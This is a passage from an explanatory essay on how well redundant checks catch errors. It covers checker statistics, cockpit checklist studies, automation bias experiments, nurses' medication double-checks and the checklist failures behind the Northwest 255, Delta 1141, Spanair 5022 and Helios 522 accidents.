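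Nuclear plants also try to keep failures from sharing a cause. The guide describes three pumps that receive the same maintenance, one pump a month, and each is tested a month after its maintenance. A mistake on the first pump will probably be found before anyone can repeat it on the third. Having different people do the work also makes a repeated mistake less likely.

Different equipment may still share a part. The handbook mentions a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which packing failed in two kinds of pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine. The different drives gave no protection because the fault was in the packing.

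The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, from zero to complete. Each level has its own equation for the chance that the second action fails, as Yang and Park describe in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The analyst chooses a level by judging how closely the two actions are connected, which amounts to estimating m.

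### False alarms and the value of a pass

A checker that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero, but it is useless. To judge a checker, you also need its false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of correct work it rejects. Youden's J, named after the statistician William Youden, combines the two:

J = 1 − m − f

This score is the share of wrong work that the checker rejects, 1 − m, minus the share of correct work that it rejects, f. A perfect checker scores 1. A checker that rejects everything, accepts everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

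J does not tell you how far to trust a pass, because that also depends on how often the doer is wrong. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 functions, of which 200 are wrong, and the checker has a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It passes 50 of the wrong functions and 720 of the 800 correct ones. Of the 770 that pass, 93.5% are correct, up from 80% before the check. In general,

P(correct given a pass) = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m]

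The numerator is the share of all work that is correct and passes, and the denominator is the share that passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − f)/m, which is 3.6 here. This factor is greater than 1 exactly when J is positive.

Two checkers with the same J can be useful for different purposes. The one above has a J of 0.65, and so does a stricter one with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The stricter checker passes only 10 wrong functions along with 560 correct ones, so 98% of what it passes is correct. But it also rejects 240 correct functions, which make up more than half of its rejections. The better choice depends on whether missing an error is worse than spending time rechecking correct work.

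When errors are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one setting in 1,000 is wrong, and the checker catches 90% of the wrong ones but also objects to 1% of the correct ones. In 100,000 settings, it raises 90 real alarms and 999 false ones. A person who has to respond to about eleven false alarms for every real one may stop looking carefully, and the check loses much of its value.

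False alarms can also lead the doer to spoil correct work. Let c be the chance that the doer responds to a false alarm by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. If the doer fixes every error that the checker catches, the final error rate is

p × m + (1 − p) × f × c

Suppose a doer is wrong 2% of the time, and a checker misses 20% of the errors and objects to 10% of the correct work. If the doer gives in to a quarter of the false alarms, the final error rate is 2.85%, which is higher than with no check. A pilot can usually settle a false alarm about the flaps by looking at the gauge again. False alarms are harder to settle when neither party can easily find out who is right.

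Shared difficulty also makes a pass less reliable. In the earlier example with easy and hard items, suppose the checker falsely rejects 5% of correct work. About 1 pass in 230 is then wrong, compared with 1 in 2,100 if errors were independent. That 1 in 230 is an average across both kinds of item, with about 1 wrong pass in a million on easy items and 1 in 20 on hard ones.

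## How well people check each other in practice

To estimate m, the chance that the check misses an error the doer has made, someone has to count both the errors and the catches in a real cockpit. Between 2005 and 2008, Ben Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the jumpseat, a spare seat behind the two pilots, and noted every departure from the airline's written procedures that he could see. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 departures, about 15 a flight, of which 18% were corrected.

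### Sixty flights from the jumpseat

Berman studied the airline's manual before each flight and asked the crew for permission to watch. He took notes during the flight and wrote them up afterwards as a narrative. For each departure from procedure, he tracked whether either pilot pointed it out, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it had consequences.

The two researchers call these departures "deviations" because some were not errors. For example, crews at all three airlines had to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. Pilots omitted this call or made it late 137 times, but a pilot who is listening to a controller when the call is due may be right to delay it. Of the 899 deviations, 391 were in monitoring and 314 were in operating the aircraft, which included setting its systems, programming the autopilot and planning ahead. The other 194 were in using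 checklists.

| Checklist deviation | Times seen | Times trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Crew ran a flow-then-check list as a do-list | 48 | 1 |
| Pilot answered without looking effectively | 43 | 7 |
| Crew omitted an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Pilot started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Pilot ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Pilot did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |
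| All | 194 | 28 |

In the most common deviation, a pilot skipped some or all of the flow and set the items while reading the list. One airline's flow for the descent included turning on the seat belt sign, checking the pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeated the first two items but not the scan, so a pilot who went straight to the list would do the first two only once and miss the scan. Crews usually set the items while reading that list, which led Dismukes and Berman to suspect that the prescribed procedure didn't suit real flights.

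A pilot can give a wrong checklist answer without looking at the item, or after looking at it. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a shorter account of the same study, describes both errors. One captain answered "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag, though an overhead panel showed that the rear cargo door was open. On another flight, a captain looked at the switch for an air supply and answered "On" when it was off.

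Berman could judge where pilots were looking only from the direction of their heads, so he will have missed some of these cases and wrongly counted others. He was also the only observer on each flight, so there is no measure of how closely a second observer would have agreed with him. The counts are better evidence that each kind of deviation happens on ordinary flights than of how common each kind is relative to the others.

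Crews varied widely in how many checklist deviations they made. Berman saw at most two on 31 of the flights and between three and thirteen on the other 29. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that some of the variation came from the crews themselves. Pilots on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations of all kinds, compared with 14.2 for other crews, but there were only eight such flights and the difference was borderline significant. Flights running late had no more deviations than the rest.

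Differences between crews matter for the same reason as differences between items. If some crews are lax as a whole, their flights have both the most mistakes to catch and the weakest checks.

### How much the crews caught

The second pilot caught only about 11% of all deviations, or 63% of the 161 that somebody trapped. The 18% figure also includes some caught by the pilot who had made the mistake and 17 caught by air traffic controllers. Berman spoke up about 11 deviations. In one case, a first officer had swapped the digits of a heading while the captain was busy steering onto the runway. Berman pointed this out because the aircraft might have turned towards other traffic after takeoff.

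Crews caught about 14% of the checklist deviations, and more than a third of those catches were reminders to run a list that a pilot had forgotten to call for. Excluding these reminders, the rate falls to 18 in 181, or 10%. A missing call is fairly easy to notice if you are the pilot waiting for it. But a checklist recited from memory can sound exactly like one read from the card, and nobody corrected any of the 17 recitations that Berman saw.

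Crews caught a much higher share of mistakes in operating the aircraft, 35%. They caught 14 of 18 errors on the panel where pilots give the autopilot its targets, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman think the difference may depend on how noticeable the consequences are. An aircraft turning the wrong way is easy to notice, but a skipped check changes nothing visible in the cockpit.

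In these data, the closest figure to m for a checklist comes from aircraft systems that were set wrongly. Berman saw 62 such errors, about one a flight, and somebody caught 32 of them. The other 30 went uncaught, which would put m at a little under a half. But the 32 include errors caught by any means, and some of the settings may not have been on a checklist. Berman will also have missed some errors. If those were hard to see from any seat, the crews probably missed them too, and the true m was higher. He may also have missed a few that a pilot corrected quickly, which would make m lower.

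Some of the wrong settings got past both the flow and the list. One airline flew a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s, and on a few of them the first officer had to put the pressurisation system into flight mode after engine start. On one flight the first officer didn't do this, perhaps out of habit from flying the more common version. The crew then ran two checklists that included the panel and missed the error both times.

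Dismukes and Berman emphasise that pilots ran most checklists correctly. On one type of aircraft, the lists for a flight contained 197 challenges and responses. Crews in the study averaged 3.2 checklist deviations a flight, or roughly one for every 60 challenges and responses. The researchers put the error rate lower, at "probably well under one percent", because each item can go wrong in several ways and so counts as several opportunities for error. But a single deviation can affect many items, as when a pilot skips a whole flow.

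This low rate is compatible with the low rate of trapping because nearly all checks are of settings that are already right. A crew can run almost every item properly and still miss half of the few that are wrong. Wrong settings are also more likely when the crew is busy or has just been interrupted. Berman and Dismukes observe that pilots tend to drop monitoring when their workload is heavy, which is when they need it most. A heavy workload can therefore contribute to both the error and the failure to catch it.

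### Why other studies found more trapping

Dismukes and Berman compare their 18% with two higher figures. Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich (1999) reported that crews trapped 36% of errors on airline flights with an observer aboard, and Thomas and Petrilli (2006) reported that crews detected and managed 63% in a flight simulator. Dismukes and Berman suggest that the figures differ because simulations don't fully reproduce the pressures of real flights and because Berman deliberately recorded very minor deviations that other observers would probably have ignored.

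The first part of the explanation can account only for the simulator result, because Klinect and colleagues also watched real flights. The second part fits their figure well. They recorded 1.84 errors a flight, and their crews trapped 36% of them, or about 0.7 a flight. Berman's crews trapped about 2.7 a flight. His percentage was lower because he counted eight times as many deviations, which doesn't mean his crews were less alert.

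However, the 1,000-foot calls are not enough to explain the gap. Excluding every late or omitted callout raises the share trapped only from 18% to 22%.

A pilot may also notice a deviation and let it pass, so the trapping rate is lower than the rate at which pilots notice deviations. The size of the gap is unknown because Berman, watching from the jumpseat, couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or ignored it. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, the most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error was that it was minor, and the second most common was that they hadn't seen it. Captains also caught a larger share of first officers' deviations than first officers caught of captains'.

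Letting deviations pass usually did no visible harm. The researchers traced the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights, and 89% had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 (8.5%) left the aircraft in a state the crew needed to correct, such as the wrong speed or an incorrectly set system.

### How a practised check fails

Dismukes and Berman offer an explanation of why experienced pilots miss things on a checklist. They call it somewhat speculative, because Berman didn't have the chance to discuss the deviations with the crews.

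When someone has done a simple task many times, it becomes fast and needs little thought, so reading each line of a familiar checklist card feels slow and laborious. A pilot in a hurry may stop reading the card. Or the pilot may answer the challenge automatically, saying "set" without realising that they never looked.

Even a pilot who looks at an item may see the expected setting instead of the real one. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". They say the eyes have to rest on an item for about 0.3 seconds to take in enough information, so a crew that rushes is more likely to make this mistake.

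The pilot may also answer from memory. In the challenge-response method, the pilot who answers has often set the item a minute earlier and remembers doing so, and manuals are often vague about whether that pilot has to look again. The memory is unreliable because the pilot has set the same switch on hundreds of other flights, perhaps one that morning, and can mistake one occasion for another. Setting up the aircraft first gives the method its configuration redundancy, but it also gives the pilot a reason to think the second look is unnecessary. Berman and Dismukes add that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice within a short time, and may regard it as a waste of attention.

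Interruptions cause a different kind of failure, in which nobody remembers that something is left to do. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read 1,299 incident reports, a random fifth of those that airline crews and others submitted about airline operations in 2001. They found 75 memory errors by pilots. In 74 of these, a pilot forgot to do something intended, and in the other the crew misremembered a piece of information. Because the reports are voluntary, they show the circumstances in which pilots forget things but not how often it happens.

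In a practised sequence, finishing one step reminds pilots of the next, so they are more likely to forget a step when something disrupts the sequence. In 13 of the reports, a crew landed without clearance. Controllers usually tell a crew to change to the tower's radio frequency at once, but in these cases they had typically told the crew to change later, at a particular point on the approach. In all but one of the 13, the crew forgot to change. Once they had passed that point, everything looked the same as on a normal approach where clearance had already been given. Most of the crews noticed only after landing, when they went to change frequency again.

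Pilots who check carelessly rarely face consequences that would teach them to check properly. The landing gear is nearly always down when a pilot says it is, whether or not anyone looked. Dismukes and Berman think pilots' checking habits can slowly get worse for this reason without the pilots noticing.

Most of these causes affect both pilots, who share the same expectations and both hear the controller tell them to change frequency later. The main exception is the memory of setting the item, which only the pilot who set it has. The other pilot has less reason to answer from memory, so having that pilot look at the switch is probably more useful than having the pilot who set it look again.

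### Whether a second person helps

Berman's flights all had two pilots, so they can't show how many errors one pilot would have missed alone. To find that out, researchers need to give the same task to individuals and to pairs. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, did this in work for NASA on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of looking for oneself. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer didn't alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow the computer's instruction without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it.

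An experiment with 80 students, each working alone, shows how strong the effect can be. The students had to keep a moving circle on target on a screen with a joystick, and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

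The aid did not report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false instructions, of which students followed an average of 3.92. The aid still raised overall scores from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Students with the aid did better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, so their errors were correlated with the aid's.

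Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had used professional pilots rather than students, but almost all earlier research on automation bias had tested people working alone. Skitka's next experiment tested whether a partner would help. Of the 144 students she recruited, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and handled the joystick and all the buttons. The other acted as co-pilot and also had to watch for events, while solving multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Everyone had the aid, which again missed six events and gave six false instructions.

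On average, the crews made 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors. Having a second person made no statistically significant difference to either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in a journal article.

If each student in a pair missed 1.85 of six events, or 31%, independently of the other, and the pair missed an event only when both did, the pair would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. By the same reasoning, commission errors would fall from 3.25 to about 1.8. Given how much scores varied, differences that large would very probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. The experiment is therefore good evidence against independence, but weaker evidence that the second person added nothing, because a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

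The experiment also differed from cockpit checklist use. The participants were students, the co-pilots had sums to do, and no procedure made one person read out an item and wait for the other to answer. Researchers at NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, and Skitka concludes from it that automation bias persists in trained crews. But every crew in that simulation had two members, so it couldn't measure what the second one contributed. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

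Skitka tried three ways of improving the checks. Some students were told in training that they must verify the aid's instructions, and half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Other students learned in training about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but just as many omission errors. This may be because people can check a false instruction but have nothing to check when the aid gives none. According to the later review, training cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that, since even the best-trained group followed more than two of the six false instructions.

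### When responsibility is shared

Pairs may have done no better because each member tried less hard. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. Skitka describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did when working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when detecting brief flashes on a screen, a task much closer to watching for a warning light.

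In other studies that Skitka cites, though, people worked faster or produced more ideas with others present, especially on tasks they knew well, so she had reasons to expect either result. The crew experiment didn't measure how hard each student tried, so it can't separate loafing from the simpler explanation that both students relied on the same aid. The experiment with students working alone gives some indirect support for loafing, because those who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But that is only a correlation, and the partner was a computer.

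If loafing does occur, it can raise both factors in p × m. The checker may look less carefully because they assume the doer got it right, which raises m. The doer may also take less care because somebody will check, which raises p. A check that catches half of all errors achieves nothing if knowing about it makes the doer twice as likely to err. Researchers can't measure this increase in p by planting errors to estimate m, because they fix the number of errors in advance.

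### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Double-checking has the same problem in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify the patient and the medicine before one of them gives a high-risk drug. A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of 29%. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second missed about 70% of the errors that got past the first. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

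Later research hasn't settled whether the effect is real. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues that identified only three good-quality studies. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Another systematic review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites the same work as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective, which is a stronger claim than three studies with mixed results can support.

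Surveys are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units that made no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. If checking fewer drugs explained the difference, the units with no second check should have done worst. It is more likely that the units differed in other ways, or that some were more willing to report their errors.

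Part of the difficulty is that nurses often don't do the check. In the observational studies that Zhao and colleagues describe, nurses carried out between about 50% and almost 100% of the double-checks their hospitals required. Zhao and colleagues' own review of 14 studies lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons. Some nurses told researchers they skipped the check when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. This saves time on easy cases, but a case with an unsuspected error will also look easy, so nurses may skip that check too.

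*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted hazards. The double-check had seven items, and the typical participant performed one of them. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of the time. The median participant still detected or avoided six of the eight hazards, so most of the protection seems to have come from ordinary care rather than the formal check. However, 40% missed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record, and 45% missed a documented allergy.

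Even completed checks can differ greatly. Suppose a patient needs 50 milligrams of a drug, and the bottle contains 100 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. The right volume is 2.5 millilitres, but the first nurse misreads the label as 50 milligrams in 5 millilitres and draws up 5. She shows a colleague the syringe and asks, "Can you check this is 5 millilitres?" The colleague sees 5 and agrees. Zhao and colleagues call this a "primed" check, because the second nurse knows the expected answer before starting. In an independent check, the second nurse would read the order and the label, work out 2.5 millilitres without hearing the first nurse's figure, and only then look at the syringe.

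The primed check can catch a slip in filling the syringe but not the misread label, because the second nurse never reads it. Both nurses may be attentive and honest, and the hospital's records will show two signatures either way.

Independent checks should catch more errors, but the hospital studies don't show how many more. Researchers have often recorded whether a second nurse signed, but not how that nurse arrived at the answer. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* makes the same criticism of the evidence that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, noting that most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or investigate whether nurses did it. If most of the checks in those studies were primed, the small effects are unsurprising, and we can infer little from them about what an independent check could achieve.

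By this standard, much of a cockpit checklist is primed. The airline specifies the reply to "Landing gear?", and both pilots know it by heart. This matters less for the gear than for a drug dose, because "down" is the right answer on every normal landing and the pilots only have to check whether it is true. The flap setting for takeoff is more like the dose because it changes from flight to flight. To check it independently, the second pilot would have to calculate it again before hearing the first pilot's figure.

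## Accidents that the checklist did not stop

The crews who crashed at Detroit in 1987 and at Madrid in 2008 took off with the flaps at zero, although both knew they wanted 11 degrees. With the flaps and slats retracted, an airliner needs much more speed to fly, so if it leaves the ground at the planned speed, it can barely climb and is close to stalling. Repeating the takeoff calculation would not have saved either crew, because they already knew the setting they wanted. To catch the error, a pilot only had to look properly at the flap lever or gauge, and both airlines had a checklist that called for this.

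### Northwest 255: nobody ran the list

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit for Phoenix and hit a light pole beyond the end of the runway. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. In *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, on which the flaps were the first item.

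Northwest's first officers extended the flaps once the aircraft had taxied clear of the parking area, and they didn't have to tell the captain. On flight 255, the first officer was busy at that point copying down a new weather broadcast and then looking up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter runway the controller had just assigned. By the time he finished, the aircraft was well past the place where he usually extended the flaps. The NTSB thought he might have delayed extending them in case the new runway needed a different setting.

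The taxi checklist should have caught the omission. The first officer was supposed to read "Flaps", check the lever, the gauge and a light for the slats, and call out the setting. The captain would then check the gauge and repeat the setting. The cockpit voice recorder picked up neither call. The captain never asked for the checklist, and the first officer didn't prompt him, although the airline's manual required him to do so when the request was late.

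Most of the other lists before takeoff had an obvious cue, such as the closing of the cabin door, the start of the last engine or the line at the edge of the runway. The taxi list could begin at any time once the aircraft was moving, and crews usually finished it within a minute or two. This crew missed a turn and spent almost two minutes working out the runway and the route. By then they were in a part of the airport where they would normally have finished the list, and the NTSB believes both pilots thought they had. Nothing on the printed card showed which lists were done. The crew had nearly two minutes between being allowed onto the runway and being cleared to take off, so they were not short of time at the end.

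The procedure relied on both pilots to start each list. On this flight the first officer had been starting the lists alone, and neither pilot seemed to find this odd. The NTSB inferred that both had grown used to it on other flights, though it could not say how common the habit was at the airline. The captain had in effect stopped backing up the first officer's memory, so distracting one pilot was enough to make the crew miss the whole list.

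The crew got one clue at the start of the takeoff run, when the automatic throttle would not engage. They had not switched the thrust computer to takeoff mode, which was another step on the taxi checklist. They fixed this within about 17 seconds and continued the takeoff. The flap gauge and the slat light were at or beyond the edge of the area that pilots normally watch during takeoff.

Until December 1986, eight months before the crash, the flaps had also been on the list that Northwest crews read just before takeoff. The airline had added the item to the taxi list in 1985 and kept it on both lists only for a transition period. The crew of flight 255 read the before-takeoff list, which now had four items, and completed three of them properly. If the flaps had still been on that list, the crew would probably have had a second chance to notice that they were not set. Degani and Wiener recount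 that in 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 took off without flaps and crashed, the NTSB asked that every airline's checklists remind crews of all critical items immediately before takeoff.

### Delta 1141 and Spanair 5022: the right answer with the flaps up

On 31 August 1988, a year after the Detroit accident, Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed moments after taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that investigators found both the flaps and the flap lever in the retracted position. At the NTSB's hearing, the pilots' union, which was defending the crew, disputed Boeing's wind-tunnel data, but the lever's position is separate evidence.

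Unlike the Northwest crew, the Delta 727 crew mentioned earlier did run the taxi checklist, but they ran it improperly and apparently recited the flap setting from habit. The flaps and slats were retracted, so a look at the lever, the gauge or the slat light would have shown that the usual reply was wrong.

The record is fuller for Spanair flight 5022, which crashed on takeoff from Madrid for Gran Canaria on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, describes the flight in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011). The aircraft was the same type as the one at Detroit.

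The crew had taxied out once that day with the flaps correctly at 11 degrees. They returned to the parking area because a temperature probe was overheating, and mechanics disconnected its heater. When the crew started the engines again, they were well behind schedule and the flaps were up.

The crew then failed to set or check the flaps at four points, according to the commission's findings as listed by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. They did not move the flap lever after starting the engines. They did not cross-check the lever and the lights on the after-start checklist, where the flaps were the last of nine items. Just as they reached that item, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they never went back to it. They also skipped the flap check in the takeoff briefing.

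The last chance to catch the error came at the runway, when the first officer read out the final items on the takeoff list: "eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed". Eleven was the planned flap setting, but the flight data recorder shows that the flaps stayed at zero from the start of the second taxi. The commission concluded that this "was not a real check" of the flaps and slats, and it attributes the first officer's mistake to expectation. He had seen the flaps at 11 on the same aircraft less than an hour before, which may have made the number feel familiar.

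Spanair's documents did not make clear which pilot should check the flaps. The detailed checklist in the manual split the flap item into five tasks, three for the pilot on the right, one for the pilot on the left and one for both. The short version used in the cockpit assigned the whole item to the pilot on the right. When CIAIAC interviewed Spanair pilots, they disagreed about how to set and verify the flaps. Colleagues remembered the captain of flight 5022 as someone who asked for the flaps himself. Other pilots said that the first officer usually asked for permission to move the lever, and that the captain often had to delay this because the area around the aircraft wasn't clear. If each pilot on flight 5022 was waiting for the other to begin, having two pilots would have made the step easier to miss.

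### Helios 522: a wrong setting that passed three checks

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Larnaca, in Cyprus, for Athens with its cabin pressure control set to manual instead of automatic. The cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. Both pilots became incapacitated, and the autopilot followed the programmed route until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Greek accident board found that the crew had failed to recognise the setting during the preflight procedure, the before-start checklist and the after-takeoff checklist.

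Nobody knows what the pilots said at those items. The aircraft crashed almost three hours after takeoff, and *B733, en-route, northwest of Athens Greece, 2005* notes that the voice recorder held only 30 minutes of sound, so any exchange from before the flight would have been recorded over. It is impossible to tell whether the pilots looked at the selector and saw what they expected, or didn't look at it at all.

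Berman and Dismukes imagine how it could have happened to a careful pilot. The maintenance department has left the selector on manual. The captain glances at the panel, looks at a different knob for the landing altitude, and answers "Set". After takeoff, the captain sees that the pressure gauge has moved off zero and answers "Checked". The gauge has moved because some pressure builds up even in manual mode, though not enough to keep people conscious. Their reconstruction shows how a pilot could look before answering both times and still not check the selector.

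The warning horn did sound on this flight, but the pilots did not work out what it meant. On the 737, the same horn warns of a wrong takeoff configuration on the ground and of low cabin pressure in the air. Pilots hear it in preflight tests but hardly ever as a pressure warning. The crew also failed to identify a caution light and the sign that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. Low oxygen impairs thinking, and both pilots were breathing the same air, so the fault disabled both the doer and the checker.

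On another flight the checklist also failed, but the crew recognised the horn in time to act. *Cabin altitude warning highlights the importance of checklist management* (2019), a report by the Australian accident investigator ATSB, describes a 737 flight from Sydney to Melbourne in July 2018. The plane climbed through 13,500 feet with the switches for both air-conditioning units off. When the horn sounded, the pilots put on oxygen masks. The first officer, who was flying, saw that the switches were off and immediately turned them to automatic.

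### The takeoff warning as a lost third check

Airliners have a takeoff warning that sounds if the crew applies takeoff power with the flaps in the wrong position. It is a third check, after the flow and the checklist. The warning failed on all three aircraft that took off without flaps.

At Detroit, the warning had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the loss to a circuit breaker, a switch that cuts the current in an overload, but could not determine why it had stopped conducting. Somebody might have pulled it to silence a nuisance alarm, although there was no evidence of this. It might have tripped unnoticed, or it might have looked closed while dirt or tarnish blocked the current. Another pilot riding in the cockpit had heard the warning after the landing at Saginaw earlier that day, so it was working then.

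Pilots can't easily notice that a warning like this has failed, because it is also silent when the aircraft is correctly configured. The aircraft had a light for faults inside the warning unit, but the light did not come on when the unit lost power. The crew's only other protection was the checklist, which required both pilots to inspect the circuit breakers before starting the engines. The panel was behind the captain's seat, where the first officer could see it best. The first officer began to answer, the captain said "Checked", and they moved on within about two seconds. A careful inspection might still have found nothing, since the breaker may have opened later or may have looked normal. But the third check depended partly on the same hurried checklist as the second.

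False alarms may also have played a part at Dallas. The encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines Flight 1141* reports that a switch in the 727's warning system had been modified, on Boeing's instructions, to stop the alarm from sounding unnecessarily during taxi. This is the trade-off between false alarms and misses described earlier, although the modification may not be why the warning stayed silent. On the type of aircraft involved at Madrid, the takeoff warning is wired through a relay in the system that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground. Investigators analysed the relay three times between 2009 and 2011 but could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

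A crew that expects a warning may also take its absence as confirmation. The NTSB thought the silence at Detroit strengthened the pilots' belief that the flaps were set. When the stall warnings began after takeoff, they probably concluded that they had flown into a sudden change of wind, which controllers had warned about. The recovery procedure for that does not involve moving the flaps. At Madrid, the first officer's first words after the stall warning were "engine failure?" Both crews had only a few seconds to respond and seem to have used them on the wrong problem.

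Some Northwest pilots deliberately relied on the warning. During taxi they briefly pushed the throttles forward, and if nothing sounded, they assumed the aircraft was ready for takeoff. If the warning had failed, they would hear nothing even when the aircraft was not set up correctly. The NTSB found no sign that the crew of flight 255 had relied on the warning in this way. Earl Wiener, co-author of the NASA checklist study, testified at the board's hearing about a more general pattern that researchers called "primary backup inversion". The machine is supposed to back up the pilot, but pilots come to wait for the machine. For example, Wiener had seen pilots who were due to make a call 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude wait for the automatic alert, which came at 700 feet, and then say "a thousand to go".

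How often a silent failure matters depends on how often somebody tests the warning. If w is the chance that it fails when the crew has missed the wrong flap setting, the chance of an unsafe takeoff becomes

p × m × w

In the earlier illustration, the flow and the checklist together let through one wrong flap setting in a thousand flights. Suppose the warning breaks down once in 10,000 flights and stays broken until the next test. If the crew tests it before every flight, w is at most about one in 10,000, and an unsafe takeoff happens about once in ten million flights. If it is tested only once every 100 flights, a broken warning goes unnoticed for about 50 flights on average, so w is about one in 200, and an unsafe takeoff happens about once in 200,000 flights.

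After the Detroit accident, some airlines began testing the warning before every flight. The NTSB supported this but pointed out that a test cannot reveal a failure that happens afterwards. It also recommended making the fault light come on when the warning unit loses power.

### Which errors a second person could have caught

The table sets out what went wrong with the check in each accident.

| Flight | What the pilots could have seen | What happened to the checklist | What they said at the item | What the warning did |
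|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest 255 | Flap gauge at zero, slat light off | Never run | Nothing | Silent, no power |
| Delta 1141 | Flap lever and gauge at zero | Run, but improperly | Apparently the usual reply | Failed |
| Spanair 5022 | Flap lever and gauge at zero, slat light off | Item skipped, then answered on a later list | "Eleven" | Silent, cause unknown |
| Helios 522 | Selector on manual | Setting missed in one procedure and on two lists | Unknown | Sounded, but the crew misunderstood it |

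The second pilot can keep a crew from skipping the list by remembering it. This usually worked on the flights that Berman observed. But the second pilot's memory helps only if it doesn't depend on the first pilot's. At Detroit, a missed turn and a change of runway disrupted both pilots' routine. Tying the list to a fixed event, as the FAA guidance recommends, would have relied less on either pilot's memory.

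If one pilot answers without looking, a second pilot who looks has a very good chance of catching the mistake. The Delta and Spanair crews needed no calculation or special knowledge to do this, because both pilots could check the evidence. But neither crew made a second check that was independent of the first pilot's answer. At Madrid, the first officer read out the final items and also gave their values, so the captain heard "eleven" before he had any reason to look at the gauge. If the first officer had read only "flaps", the captain would have had to find the number himself.

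When both pilots hold the same false belief, it is harder for one to correct the other. At Detroit, the flight data recorder and the position of the flap lever in the wreckage both showed that flight 255's flaps were up. Yet two other Northwest first officers told investigators that they had seen the flaps extended. One was in the aircraft directly behind, and the other was parked about 150 feet from the runway and watched flight 255 roll past. One of them added that extended flaps were normal. Neither had heard the crew or been part of the distractions during the taxi, but both shared the crew's experience of thousands of takeoffs with the flaps out. They were also recalling a brief glimpse after a disaster, so it's impossible to say whether they saw the wing incorrectly or misremembered it.

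On Helios 522, a third pilot with the same training might have misunderstood the horn too, and would soon have been short of oxygen. A different sound for low cabin pressure, or a separate message naming the problem, would have removed one source of the confusion.

### What accident reports leave out

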